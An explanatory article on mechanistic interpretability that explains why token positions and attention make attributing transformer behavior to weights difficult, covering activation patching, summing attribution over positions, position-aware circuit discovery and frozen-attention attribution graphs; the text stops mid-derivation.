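# How Token Position and Context Length Complicate Attributing Model Behavior to Weights

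## Positions, weights and attribution in a transformer

In the study of neural networks, attribution means scoring how much a part of the input or the network contributed to an output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow, use these scores to find what in a language model produces a given behavior. The most ambitious attempts try to trace the behavior to the weights, the trained numbers that stay fixed whatever text the model receives.

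Two properties of the transformer, the architecture of nearly all large language models, make it harder to attribute a model's behavior to particular weights. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in the text, so a single weight is used once for every token. Its attention layers also carry information between positions, so a weight's effect at one position can change the output at another. A score for a weight is therefore incomplete without the positions where the weight mattered and the path its effect took through the model.

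### One prompt, nine positions

Consider the prompt "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an example from Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are mostly words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. If each word and the full stop make one token, the prompt has nine positions:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
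|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The | cat | sat | on | the | mat | . | The | cat |

A decoder-only transformer, the usual kind for generating text, predicts the next token at every position. The prediction that matters here is at position 9, where "sat" is a good continuation.

The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Each position $t$ then has its own running vector, the residual stream $x_t$. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, and each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back in. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer's output cancels it. After the last layer, the unembedding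 matrix converts the stream at each position into one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

An MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies $x_t$ by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons), multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream at $t$. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes weight sharing as applying the same weight matrix $W$ to every input $x_1, \dots, x_T$, which gives outputs $y_t = Wx_t$. MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's weights.

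If the model had only these parts and no other information about position, its outputs at positions 2 and 9 would be the same, because both positions hold "cat" and go through the same weights. Elhage and colleagues consider the extreme case of a transformer with no layers, which can learn at best which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". In a transformer, a position receives information from the rest of the text only through attention.

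### One attention head

An attention layer consists of several heads, which run in parallel and each add their own output to the residual stream. A head computes a query, a key and a value at every position, using three weight matrices:

$$q_t = W_Q x_t, \qquad k_s = W_K x_s, \qquad v_s = W_V x_s$$

Here $t$ is the position the head is computing and $s$ a position it may read from. The score between the two is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the vectors' length $d$ (often 64 or 128):

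$$a_{t,s} = \frac{q_t^\top k_s}{\sqrt{d}}$$

A softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and the head's output is a weighted sum of values, passed through a fourth matrix:

$$A_{t,s} = \frac{e^{a_{t,s}}}{\sum_{s' \le t} e^{a_{t,s'}}}, \qquad h_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, v_s$$

Both sums stop at $t$ because of the causal mask, which sets the head's attention weight on every later position to zero. During training the model predicts all the next tokens of a text at once, and without the mask it could copy each answer from the position to the right. For attribution, the mask means that a change at position 3 can alter the outputs at positions 3 to 9 but not those at positions 1 and 2.

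Suppose that at position 9 a head gives position 3 a score of 4 and the other eight positions a score of 0. Since $e^4 \approx 54.6$, position 3 receives $54.6/62.6$, or 87 percent of the attention, and the output is mostly the value from "sat". If the score of position 5 also rises to 4, the share of position 3 drops to 47 percent, although nothing at position 3 has changed, because the softmax makes every attention weight depend on all the scores in its row.

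Elhage and colleagues stress that a head's work has two separate parts. The query and key matrices determine which positions the head reads from, and the value and output matrices determine what information it carries from them. They also warn against treating the residual stream at a position as a representation of the token there. After the first attention layer, the stream at position 3 can hold information from positions 1 and 2, and a later head that reads from position 3 can pick up any of it.

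### How scores come to depend on distance

A plain dot product compares the contents of two tokens without accounting for the distance between them. Some models, such as GPT-2, add a learned vector for each position to the embeddings. Rotary position embedding, which *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced, is now more common. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) calls it a core component of modern transformers for language, vision and 3D data.

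The rotary method leaves the residual stream alone and acts on queries and keys just before the dot product. It splits each vector into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates that point by an angle proportional to the position. Write $R^t$ for the whole set of rotations at position $t$. Transposing a rotation reverses it, so

$$(R^t q_t)^\top (R^s k_s) = q_t^\top R^{\,s-t} k_s$$

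and only the difference $s - t$ remains. For a single pair that turns by $g$ radians per token, with the query at angle $\alpha$ and the key at angle $\beta$ before rotation, the contribution to the score is $|q|\,|k| \cos(\alpha - \beta + (t-s)g)$. The fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token. The slowest turns by roughly 1/10,000 of a radian in the default setting, and more slowly still in models such as Llama 3.

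The formula shows how a head can single out the previous token, whatever that token is. If all keys are identical and the query is set one radian behind them, the cosine for the fastest pair is 1 at a distance of one token and 0.54 at distances of zero and two. The cosine is also high, at 0.96, at a distance of seven, where the pair has almost completed a turn, but longer vectors widen the gap between scores and the softmax amplifies it. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a head can be arbitrarily sharp and reports heads of this kind in Google's Gemma 7B, including a previous-token head in the first layer. Most of the model's heads rely on the slow pairs, which hardly turn over short distances, and Barbero and colleagues suspect that these pairs carry meaning.

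Su and colleagues listed the decay of dependence between tokens with distance as an advantage of rotary position embeddings. Barbero and colleagues show that this decay occurs when queries and keys already point the same way, but not in general. For any query and any distance, some key gets the most attention at exactly that distance. With random Gaussian queries and keys, the expected attention score is zero at every distance. We therefore can't assume that a token has a weak effect just because it is far away.

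The rotation has no trained parameters and doesn't change the value vectors. The attention scores vary with position even though $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the same at all nine positions.

Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, measured how far position and content can be separated in an older model, GPT-2 small, by splitting the keys of its first layer into a positional part and a content part. The positional part gives the attention pattern a head would show if every token were identical. These patterns were either concentrated on nearby tokens, slowly decaying, or nearly uniform. For the six heads Gibson studied most closely, this approximate split typically misplaced about 5 percent of the attention. Attention in those six heads decays slowly, and together they act much like a weighted average of the surrounding text. One neuron that takes input from them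 distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Its value at any position is the sum of small contributions from a long stretch of text, so no single earlier token accounts for it.

### The induction mechanism

At the other extreme, the simplest well-understood mechanism that needs several positions depends on a few exact tokens. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, the mechanism raises the probability that "B" comes next. In the cat prompt, A is "cat" and B is "sat". Elhage and colleagues found this mechanism in transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs, where two heads carry it out.

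The first-layer head is a previous-token head. At position 3 it reads from position 2 and adds a vector to the residual stream that amounts to "the token before this one was *cat*". The second-layer head is the induction head. At position 9 its query encodes "cat", and its keys come from the part of the stream where the previous-token head has written. The best match is therefore position 3, which follows "cat", rather than position 2, which holds "cat" itself. The value from position 3 carries "sat" to position 9, where it raises the logit of "sat". If there is no earlier match, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and contributes almost nothing.

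One layer is not enough for this. In the first layer, the key at position 3 can reflect only the token "sat" and its position, because no head has yet moved information about "cat" there.

The mechanism does not rely on a stored list of phrases, since the induction heads still attended to the right places when Elhage and colleagues ran their model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Olsson and colleagues later defined an induction head as one that completes repeated random sequences in this way. They rate the evidence that such heads produce most in-context learning (the improvement in prediction as a text goes on) as strong and causal in small attention-only models, and as correlational in large ones. The mechanism needs at least two heads and can involve more. After publication, Elhage and colleagues corrected a software error in one diagram, and the corrected version shows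 two of the induction heads also drawing on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### What an attribution can point to

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han et al., 2025) sorts attribution methods by whether they score input features, training examples or model components. It argues that all three groups use much the same techniques (perturbations, gradients and linear approximations). For a transformer, the last group should be split further into activations and weights, because a component has a separate activation at each position but only one set of weights.

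An attribution can then point to an input token, such as "sat" at position 3, an activation at one position, such as the output of the previous-token head at position 3, or a weight, such as an entry in that head's value matrix. That entry has no position, and the model uses it at all nine positions.

Factual recall shows that finding the activations behind an answer does not necessarily identify which weights to edit. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", a model predicts "Paris". The tokens of the name are responsible, since replacing them with "The Colosseum" changes the answer to "Rome". To find the activations responsible, causal tracing disrupts the name and then restores internal activations one group at a time to see which bring the answer back. It pointed to MLP layers in the early to middle part of the network, at the last token of the name. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023)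 found that tracing results do not indicate which layer's weights to edit to change a fact, even though they seem to show where the fact is stored. An edit to an earlier or later layer can override what the traced layer contributes. The traced token position was still useful for editing, since the editing method worked better on average when it targeted the last token of the name.

How much a model uses a given weight also varies from position to position. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) broke the 24 weight matrices of a small language model into simple pieces, and about 10,000 of these remained active after training. The model used about 205 of them on average at each position.

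### Measuring an effect

Claiming that something contributed to an output means comparing the output with what it would otherwise have been. The comparison usually uses a clean prompt, which produces the behavior, and a counterfactual prompt ("corrupted" in many papers), which differs from it in some chosen respect. In activation patching, the experimenter saves an activation from a run on one prompt, inserts it into a run on the other and records how the output changes.

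Patching detects only the parts of a model that handle the difference between the two prompts, so the choice of counterfactual determines what the experiment can find, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) emphasize in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. If the counterfactual is "The cat slept on the mat. The cat", the previous-token head at position 3 writes the same thing in both runs, because the preceding token is "cat" in both. Patching its output there changes nothing, and a hasty reader would wrongly conclude that the head plays no role. With "The dog sat on the mat. The cat" as the counterfactual, the final "cat" no longer has an earlier match, and patching in the head's clean output at position 3 should bring the match back.

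The two prompts should also have the same number of tokens. Otherwise, position 9 in one run corresponds to a different position in the other, and the patch changes position as well as content. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend replacing key tokens with similar ones of equal length. The main alternative is to add random noise to the embeddings, and the choice of method can change the conclusion. In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak of importance for factual recall around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak under token replacement. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur in ordinary use.

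The direction of patching also matters. Inserting a clean activation into the counterfactual run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behavior, while inserting a counterfactual activation into the clean run tests whether the behavior needs the original. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the two words together. If the counterfactual consists of random words, restoring the head's output doesn't recover the prediction, because "Peace" is still missing, but replacing the head's output in the clean run destroys it.

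The experimenter also needs a number to stand for the output. The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one, here "sat" minus "slept". Zhang and Nanda rescale it as

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{counterfactual}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{counterfactual}}}$$

so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. If the difference is 5 in the clean run, −5 in the counterfactual run and 2.5 after patching, the patch has recovered 0.75 of the behavior. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution over next tokens with that of the clean run:

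$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P) = \sum_y P_{\text{clean}}(y) \log \frac{P_{\text{clean}}(y)}{P(y)}$$

This measure is zero when the two distributions agree and grows with any difference between them, including differences irrelevant to the question. The logit difference ignores whatever raises "sat" and "slept" equally, which is usually an advantage, but it can mislead when a patch simply damages the model, because damage also lowers the wrong answer's logit. Heimersheim and Nanda still trust the logit difference most. They advise against relying on raw probabilities, because adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty.

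A component affects the output directly when the unembedding converts its contribution to the residual stream into logits, and indirectly when that contribution changes the outputs of later components. A component can directly affect only the logits at the position where it writes. For example, the model computes the logits at position 9 from the final residual stream at that position alone, so a contribution written at an earlier position can reach them only through an attention head.

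Whether an effect is direct depends on what the analyst counts as a step. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) draw graphs whose nodes are mostly features, the units of an interpretable substitute for the model's MLP layers, each at a particular position. They hold the attention weights fixed and treat passage through an attention head as part of the connection between nodes, so an effect from position 3 on position 9 can count as direct.

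By the stricter definition, the previous-token head in the cat prompt has both direct and indirect effects. At position 9, it copies some information about "The" from position 8 into the residual stream, which goes straight to the unembedding and may change the logits slightly. At position 3, it writes the information about "cat" that the prediction of "sat" depends on, and this reaches the output only through the induction head. The same four matrices produce both effects, and a single score for those matrices adds them together.

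## What is lost when scores are added up over positions

A single score for a weight matrix has to combine effects from several positions, and gradient methods combine them by adding. Take a linear layer $y_t = Wx_t$ and a loss $L$, which can be any number computed from the model's output. A change in $W$ alters $y_t$ at every position, so the chain rule gives one term per position:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t\, x_t^\top, \qquad \delta_t = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_t}$$

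The vector $\delta_t$ measures how $L$ responds to a small change in the layer's output at position $t$, including effects that reach later positions through attention. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) use this sum in *Backward Lens* to prove that the rank of the gradient (the number of independent directions in it) cannot exceed the number of tokens. On the nine-token cat prompt, the gradient for a matrix with millions of entries has rank at most nine. If $L$ depends only on the last prediction, the gradient for the final MLP layer has rank one, because no later attention head can carry information from the other eight positions to position 9. In earlier layers, several positions usually contribute.

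Now remove from $W$ a rank-one piece $uv^\top$, which reads along the direction $v$ and writes along the direction $u$. The layer's output at position $t$ changes by $-u\,(v^\top x_t)$, and to first order the loss changes by

$$\Delta L \approx -\sum_{t=1}^{T} (v^\top x_t)(u^\top \delta_t)$$

Each term estimates the effect of removing the piece at one position while keeping it at all the others.

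Suppose a text has two positions, $v^\top x_t$ is 1 at both, and $u^\top \delta_t$ is −3 at position 1 and 3 at position 2. Removing the piece at position 1 would raise the loss by 3, and removing it at position 2 would lower the loss by 3, so the terms add up to zero. Zero is the right estimate of how much this loss would change if somebody deleted the piece from the weights, but it is a wrong measure of whether the model uses the piece, since the piece matters at both positions.

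All of this assumes small changes, and removing a whole piece may not be one. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which uses gradients to score pieces of weights, cites earlier findings that first-order estimates are fairly accurate in many cases but not all.

### Cancellation and overestimation

Most researchers who look for circuits score connections between components rather than pieces of a matrix. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that someone proposes as the mechanism of a behavior. A connection, or edge, runs from a component $u$ to a later component $v$ that reads $u$'s output from the residual stream. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of patching every edge from a few runs of the model instead of one run per edge.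 At position $t$ the estimate is

$$g_t(u \to v) = (z^*_{u,t} - z_{u,t})^\top\, \nabla_{v,t} M$$

where $z_{u,t}$ is the output of $u$ on the clean prompt, $z^*_{u,t}$ its output on the counterfactual prompt, and $\nabla_{v,t} M$ the gradient of the output measure $M$, usually a logit difference, with respect to the input of $v$. The method then ranks the edges by absolute score and keeps the highest.

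Researchers usually sum $g_t$ over all positions before the ranking. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) sums over the length of the prompt, then averages over prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) sums its component scores in the same way.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe two errors that follow. In cancellation, positive and negative scores of the same edge offset each other. In overestimation, an edge with small effects at many positions outranks an edge with a large effect at one. They illustrate each with three edges and two positions:

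| Error | Edge | Score at position 1 | Score at position 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | A | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| | B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| | C | −10 | 12 | 2 |
| Overestimation | D | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| | E | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| | F | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Edge A has by far the strongest effects in its group, and edge D has the strongest single effect in its own, but both rank last when their scores are summed over positions.

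Haklay and colleagues measured how much cancellation and overestimation change the ranking of edges in GPT-2 small. They used the indirect-object task, in which the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should answer "Mary". For cancellation, they compared a ranking that takes absolute values at each position before adding with one that adds within each prompt first. The two lists of the top 1 percent of edges differed in 17.1 percent of their edges. For overestimation, they compared the sum of absolute values with the largest absolute value at any single position, and the lists differed in 17.5 percent. As a control, they applied one ranking method to different subsets of the prompts, which gave differences of only 3.9 and 3.6 percent, so sampling noise explains little of the disagreement. Among the top 10 percent of edges, the differences were smaller,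 at 12.1 and 12.4 percent, but still more than five times their controls.

The sum of absolute values is the ranking trusted in the cancellation test but doubted in the overestimation test. Taking absolute values prevents cancellation, but it also adds every small effect to an edge's score, whatever the effect's sign. Neither test shows which ranking finds the edges the model's behavior depends on. Finding that out requires building circuits from the rankings and running them.

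Cancellation may also be milder on other tasks. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on copying from sequences of the form "A B C D … A B C", where the right answer is "D". When they scored each edge at each position, 7 to 13 percent of the total attribution canceled in the sum. Scores of opposite sign had little opportunity to cancel, because 64 to 74 percent of the total attribution lay at the position making the prediction and the clean and counterfactual prompts differed at only five positions. This result doesn't contradict the one for GPT-2, because it measures cancellation across all edges rather than the top-ranked ones, and a few important edges can lose most of their score while the total hardly changes.

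### Position-aware edge attribution patching

Haklay and colleagues propose an alternative, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), which gives each component a separate node at every position and each edge a separate score. It scores edges between components at the same position with the formula above. Information travels between positions only through attention heads, so PEAP adds edges within each head, from every position $s$ the head may read to the position $t$ it is computing.

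Each pair of positions gets three such edges. To score one of them, PEAP recomputes the head's output at $t$ with a single ingredient taken from the counterfactual prompt:

- For the value edge, it replaces $v_s$ and keeps the attention weights. The head's output changes by $A_{t,s} W_O (v^*_s - v_s)$.
- For the key edge, it replaces $k_s$. The score $a_{t,s}$ changes, and the softmax redistributes attention over all positions, which still hold their original values.
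- For the query edge, it replaces $q_t$, but only in the score with position $s$. The other scores in the row still use the clean query.

It then multiplies the change in the head's output by the gradient of $M$ at that output:

$$g(s \to t) = (z^*_{h,t} - z_{h,t})^\top\, \nabla_{z_{h,t}} M$$

PEAP recomputes the attention softmax exactly, so its linear approximation covers only what happens after the attention head. A gradient taken through the softmax can be close to zero when one position already has nearly all the attention.

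Which of the three edges scores high on the cat prompt should depend on the counterfactual. With "The dog sat on the mat. The cat", the induction head's key at position 3 changes because it records the token before "sat", but "sat" itself and the final "cat" stay the same. The key edge from position 3 to position 9 should therefore get a high score, and the value and query edges low ones. With "The cat slept on the mat. The cat", the key stays nearly the same and the value changes, so the value edge should get the high score instead.

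The edges with the highest scores may not form a connected path, so PEAP starts its circuit from the logits at the last position and repeatedly adds the edge with the highest absolute score that leads into a node already in the circuit. Once the circuit reaches the chosen size, PEAP discards any node without a path back to the embeddings.

Haklay and colleagues then ablate every edge outside the circuit to test its faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behavior. Soft faithfulness is the circuit's value of $M$ divided by the full model's. Hard faithfulness is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give the same top prediction.

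Their simplest test is the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small reads "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 41. In the counterfactual prompts the war starts in 1701, and $M$ is the probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones. They used 500 prompts to find circuits and another 500 to test them, and plotted faithfulness against circuit size, on a scale from about 32 to 131,000 edges. PEAP's circuits matched the faithfulness of position-blind circuits while using orders of magnitude fewer edges.

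Part of this gap comes from how circuit size is counted. A position-blind circuit must include an edge at all positions or at none, and these prompts have twelve tokens, so each included edge counts twelve times. Any reduction in size beyond a factor of about twelve must come from something else, such as a better ranking of edges.

### Index and role

Greater-Than is an easy case because all its prompts follow one template and have the same number of tokens. In other cases, we have to distinguish a position's index, which is its place in the sequence, from its role, which is its token's function in the sentence. Adding "Yesterday" to the start of the cat prompt moves "sat" from position 3 to position 4. Averaging over both prompts at position 3 would then mix the scores of "sat" with those of "cat".

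The tokenizer can also break the match. Llama-3-8B splits a four-digit year into a token of three digits and a token of one, so the two-digit "17" at the end of a Greater-Than prompt is not how a year normally starts. The model got none of these prompts right, and Haklay and colleagues could run the task only on GPT-2 small.

Their solution is a schema, an ordered list of roles, each covering a run of consecutive tokens. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the word "war" could have the role "Subject", and in another prompt "Black Plague" could fill the same role with more tokens. PEAP scores edges between individual tokens as before. For an edge $e$ between roles, it adds up the scores of all the matching token-level edges in a prompt $x$, written $f_x(e)$, and averages over the dataset $D$:

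$$g(e) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D}\; \sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

To test a circuit on a particular prompt, the method translates each role-level edge back into all its token-level edges.

The inner sum in this formula keeps the signs of the scores, so opposite effects can still cancel inside a role of several tokens. Many small effects can also still add up in a long role. A schema therefore confines both errors to single roles but doesn't remove them. The average over prompts has a similar weakness. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies PEAP to models that rate text, a task that requires comparing widely separated passages. Its prompt pairs run in both directions, and it had to add a sign correction to keep their scores from canceling.

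Writing a schema by hand takes knowledge of both the task and the model, so Haklay and colleagues automated it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude proposed a schema from each of three samples of five prompts and merged the proposals into one. The pipeline accepted the merged schema if Claude could apply it to at least 80 percent of the sampled prompts. In a second version, Claude also saw which tokens the studied model's output was most sensitive to, according to a gradient score. On Greater-Than, this extra information led Claude to separate the first two digits of the starting year from the last two, as the human-designed schema does, instead of putting the whole year into one role.

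Claude then assigned the tokens of each prompt to roles. An assignment was valid if it gave every token exactly one role and kept the roles in order. The main results use the best of three runs for each setting. In those runs, 92 to 100 percent of assignments were valid, but in one of the other runs only 48 percent were. GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B did not reach the required rate.

With schemas, position-aware circuits again reached high hard faithfulness with far fewer edges than position-blind ones. This held for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, and for Winobias, a test of gender bias, in Llama-3-8B. The Llama plots cover circuits of about 2,000 to 8 million edges, out of a total of about 26 million on indirect-object prompts and 34 million on Winobias. Circuits from the sensitivity-informed schemas were about as faithful as those from human-designed ones, and slightly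 more faithful for Llama on the indirect-object task, perhaps because the human schema came from work on GPT-2.

In a typical Winobias prompt, a doctor offers apples to a nurse "because she had too many of them", and the model has to name the person "she" refers to. The right answer is "doctor", but Llama-3-8B gave the stereotyped answer on 65 percent of such prompts. Haklay and colleagues searched for circuits using only prompts where the model made this mistake. Small circuits still often gave the right answer, but as the circuits grew, the biased answer became the more common one.

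Soft faithfulness dropped sharply for the small circuits because they favored a different answer from the full model. The drop was largest when the circuits distinguished positions. Haklay and colleagues suggest that some components push toward both answers at once, though they did not examine the components individually. If that is right, a small circuit for a biased behavior can make the model appear to do the opposite of what it does.

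The main restriction on schemas is that roles must come in the same order in every prompt. Attention carries information only from left to right, so an edge from "Mary" to "John" has no counterpart in a prompt that names John first. The indirect-object dataset contains both orders, so Haklay and colleagues had to split it in two. Treating the two names as a single role would have kept the dataset whole but mixed the names' signals. They divided the Winobias templates into eight datasets for similar reasons. The method is hard to apply to free-form conversations because they rarely share an ordered list of roles.

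### The case for ignoring position

Position-blind circuits are simpler. *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (2025) counts 158 nodes and 32,491 edges in GPT-2's graph without positions. PEAP's graph for indirect-object prompts has about 593,000 edges, eighteen times as many, and grows with prompt length. Position-blind methods also have better software support. In *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits, ordinary edge attribution patching is classed as stable and has been tested on four families of models, while PEAP is in the research tier and has been validated only for GPT-2 on the indirect-object task.

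Although its final score ignores position, *Beyond Patching* (2026) also requires clean and counterfactual prompts of equal length, because it subtracts activations position by position before adding anything up.

Circuits that ignore position can also be faithful. On their copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues pruned edges that had little effect on the output, keeping or removing each edge at all positions at once. The resulting circuits kept 3 to 31 percent of the edges, depending on the model, and retained 84 to 97.5 percent of the model's accuracy. Repeated searches found circuits with different edges that computed the same thing. A smaller or more detailed circuit, including one from PEAP, is therefore not necessarily the model's one true mechanism.

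Faithfulness scores are an unreliable basis for comparing studies. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that small changes in how researchers ablate a model can change the scores considerably. It also reviewed seven earlier studies, of which three intervened at all positions, three at specific positions, and one at specific positions to find its circuit but at all positions to test it. The comparison by Haklay and colleagues avoids some of these problems because it evaluates both kinds of circuit on the same prompts.

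A stronger argument for adding up attribution scores is that nobody can edit a weight at only one position. Anyone who plans to delete a piece of a matrix needs the combined effect, and the sum over positions is the correct first-order estimate of it. Effects at different positions also sometimes really do cancel. In the earlier example, an attention head gives position 3 an attention score of 4 and the other eight positions a score of 0, which puts 87 percent of its attention on position 3. Suppose one piece of the key matrix contributes 1 to all nine attention scores. Removing its contribution at position 3 alone would cut that position's share to 72 percent, but removing the piece everywhere would change nothing, because a softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The separate attribution scores make the piece look important even though it has no overall effect, so the sum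 gives the better answer in this case.

But the sum is correct only for the prompts that went into it. In the two-position example, deleting the piece left the total loss unchanged because the loss rose at one position by as much as it fell at the other. On a text that contains only the situation at position 1, the same deletion would raise the loss by 3, which can be seen from the separate terms but not from the sum. Someone planning an edit can still add up the separate terms, but can't recover them from the sum alone.

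An edit that acts at every position may not matter at every position. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) reports a clear example in GENERator, a model trained on genomes. Removing one row of weights from an MLP layer increased the model's prediction loss and lowered the share of the bases G and C in the DNA it generated. When the experimenters intervened at separate positions, they traced essentially all of the added loss to the row's contribution at the beginning-of-sequence position. The change in the generated DNA also depended on that position.

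## Effects that attention carries between positions

A change at one position can affect a later one through an attention head by altering the vector that the head carries or by altering how much attention each position gets.

### Two routes through one head

An attention head's output at position $t$ is $h_t = \sum_{s'} A_{t,s'} W_{OV}\, x_{s'}$, where $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. If the residual stream at an earlier position $s$ changes by a small vector $\Delta x_s$ and the attention weights stay fixed, the output changes by $A_{t,s} W_{OV}\, \Delta x_s$.

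But the change also alters the key at $s$, and with it the score $a_{t,s}$. Raising this score by a small amount $\Delta a$ raises the attention weight of $s$ by $A_{t,s}(1 - A_{t,s})\,\Delta a$ and lowers that of every other position $s'$ by $A_{t,s} A_{t,s'}\,\Delta a$. Multiplying each of these changes by the vector that the position supplies, and adding them up, gives $A_{t,s}(W_{OV}\, x_s - h_t)\,\Delta a$. The total effect is therefore

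$$\Delta h_t \approx \underbrace{A_{t,s}\, W_{OV}\, \Delta x_s}_{\text{value route}} \;+\; \underbrace{A_{t,s}\,(W_{OV}\, x_s - h_t)\,(\nabla_{x_s} a_{t,s})^\top \Delta x_s}_{\text{query-key route}}$$

Without rotary embeddings, the gradient of the score is $W_K^\top q_t / \sqrt{d}$. Rotary embeddings rotate the query in this formula according to the distance between the two positions. The formula omits the normalization that most models apply to the residual stream before passing it to a layer.

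Through the value route, the head passes on the change at $s$, scaled by the attention that $s$ receives. Through the query-key route, the content of the change affects only the size and sign of the effect. The effect always lies along $W_{OV}\, x_s - h_t$, because extra attention on $s$ moves the output away from the head's current mixture, $h_t$, and toward the vector that $s$ supplies. If those two vectors are the same, moving attention to $s$ has no effect. Both terms contain the factor $A_{t,s}$, so this approximation predicts almost no effect from a position that currently receives almost no attention, even if a larger change there would increase the attention it receives.

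In the earlier example, position 3 has an attention score of 4 and the other eight positions have scores of 0, so position 3 gets 87 percent of the attention. Suppose the value from position 3 would add 5 to the logit of "sat" if it had all the attention, and the other values add nothing. The head then contributes 4.36. Raising the 5 to 6 increases the contribution by 0.87, exactly as the value term predicts. If the score rises from 4 to 5, the query-key term predicts an increase of 0.56, but the actual increase is only 0.38. If the score falls from 4 to 0, theiterm predicts a decrease of only 2.2, but the actual decrease is 3.8.

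A single path can use both routes. In the cat prompt, information about the first "cat" reaches position 3 through the value route of the previous-token head, then affects position 9 through the query-key route of the induction head.

### Frozen attention patterns

Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention weights at those computed for the prompt, so their attribution graphs follow only the value route. They replace the MLP layers with a transcoder, which is trained to compute a layer's output from a small number of active features. In their cross-layer version, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones.

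Ameisen and colleagues also freeze the normalization denominators, so every path between two features is a linear map. The input to feature $j$, before its activation function, is a plain sum over earlier nodes:

$$z_j = \sum_i f_i\, w_{i \to j}$$

Here $f_i$ is the activation of node $i$, and $w_{i \to j}$ adds up all the paths from $i$ to $j$ through residual connections and frozen heads. The nodes include token embeddings and error nodes, which represent the part of the MLP outputs that the transcoder does not reproduce. With these included, the sum is exact for that prompt and needs no small-change approximation.

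However, the sum is exact only for the activations that occurred. Ameisen and colleagues made the same perturbations in the frozen substitute and in the real model. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancies grew considerably in later layers. They suspect that the frozen normalization accounts for much of the error in the size of the effects.

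Freezing attention patterns also leaves the graph unable to explain why a head attended where it did. When Claude 3.5 Haiku reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", it continues with "Sally". The graph shows a direct edge from "Sally" features at the first "Sally" to the output "Sally". It does not show that the earlier "Sally" matters because it follows "Aunt", which is the relationship that defines induction. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases. They suspect a similar gap in a prompt that asks for the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group" and already supplies the N. In the graph, "National" has little influence on the answer, perhaps because it acts mainly by changing attention patterns.

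Researchers still use frozen attention because it makes attribution well defined. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to diffusion models, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes fixed attention patterns as part of the standard circuit-tracing method.

### Attention scores as sums over pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add the missing half. They use sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. At each position, the residual stream becomes a sum of feature vectors $v_i$ with activations $f_{t,i}$, plus a constant bias $b$ and an error $e_t$ that the features miss. Substituting this into the attention score gives

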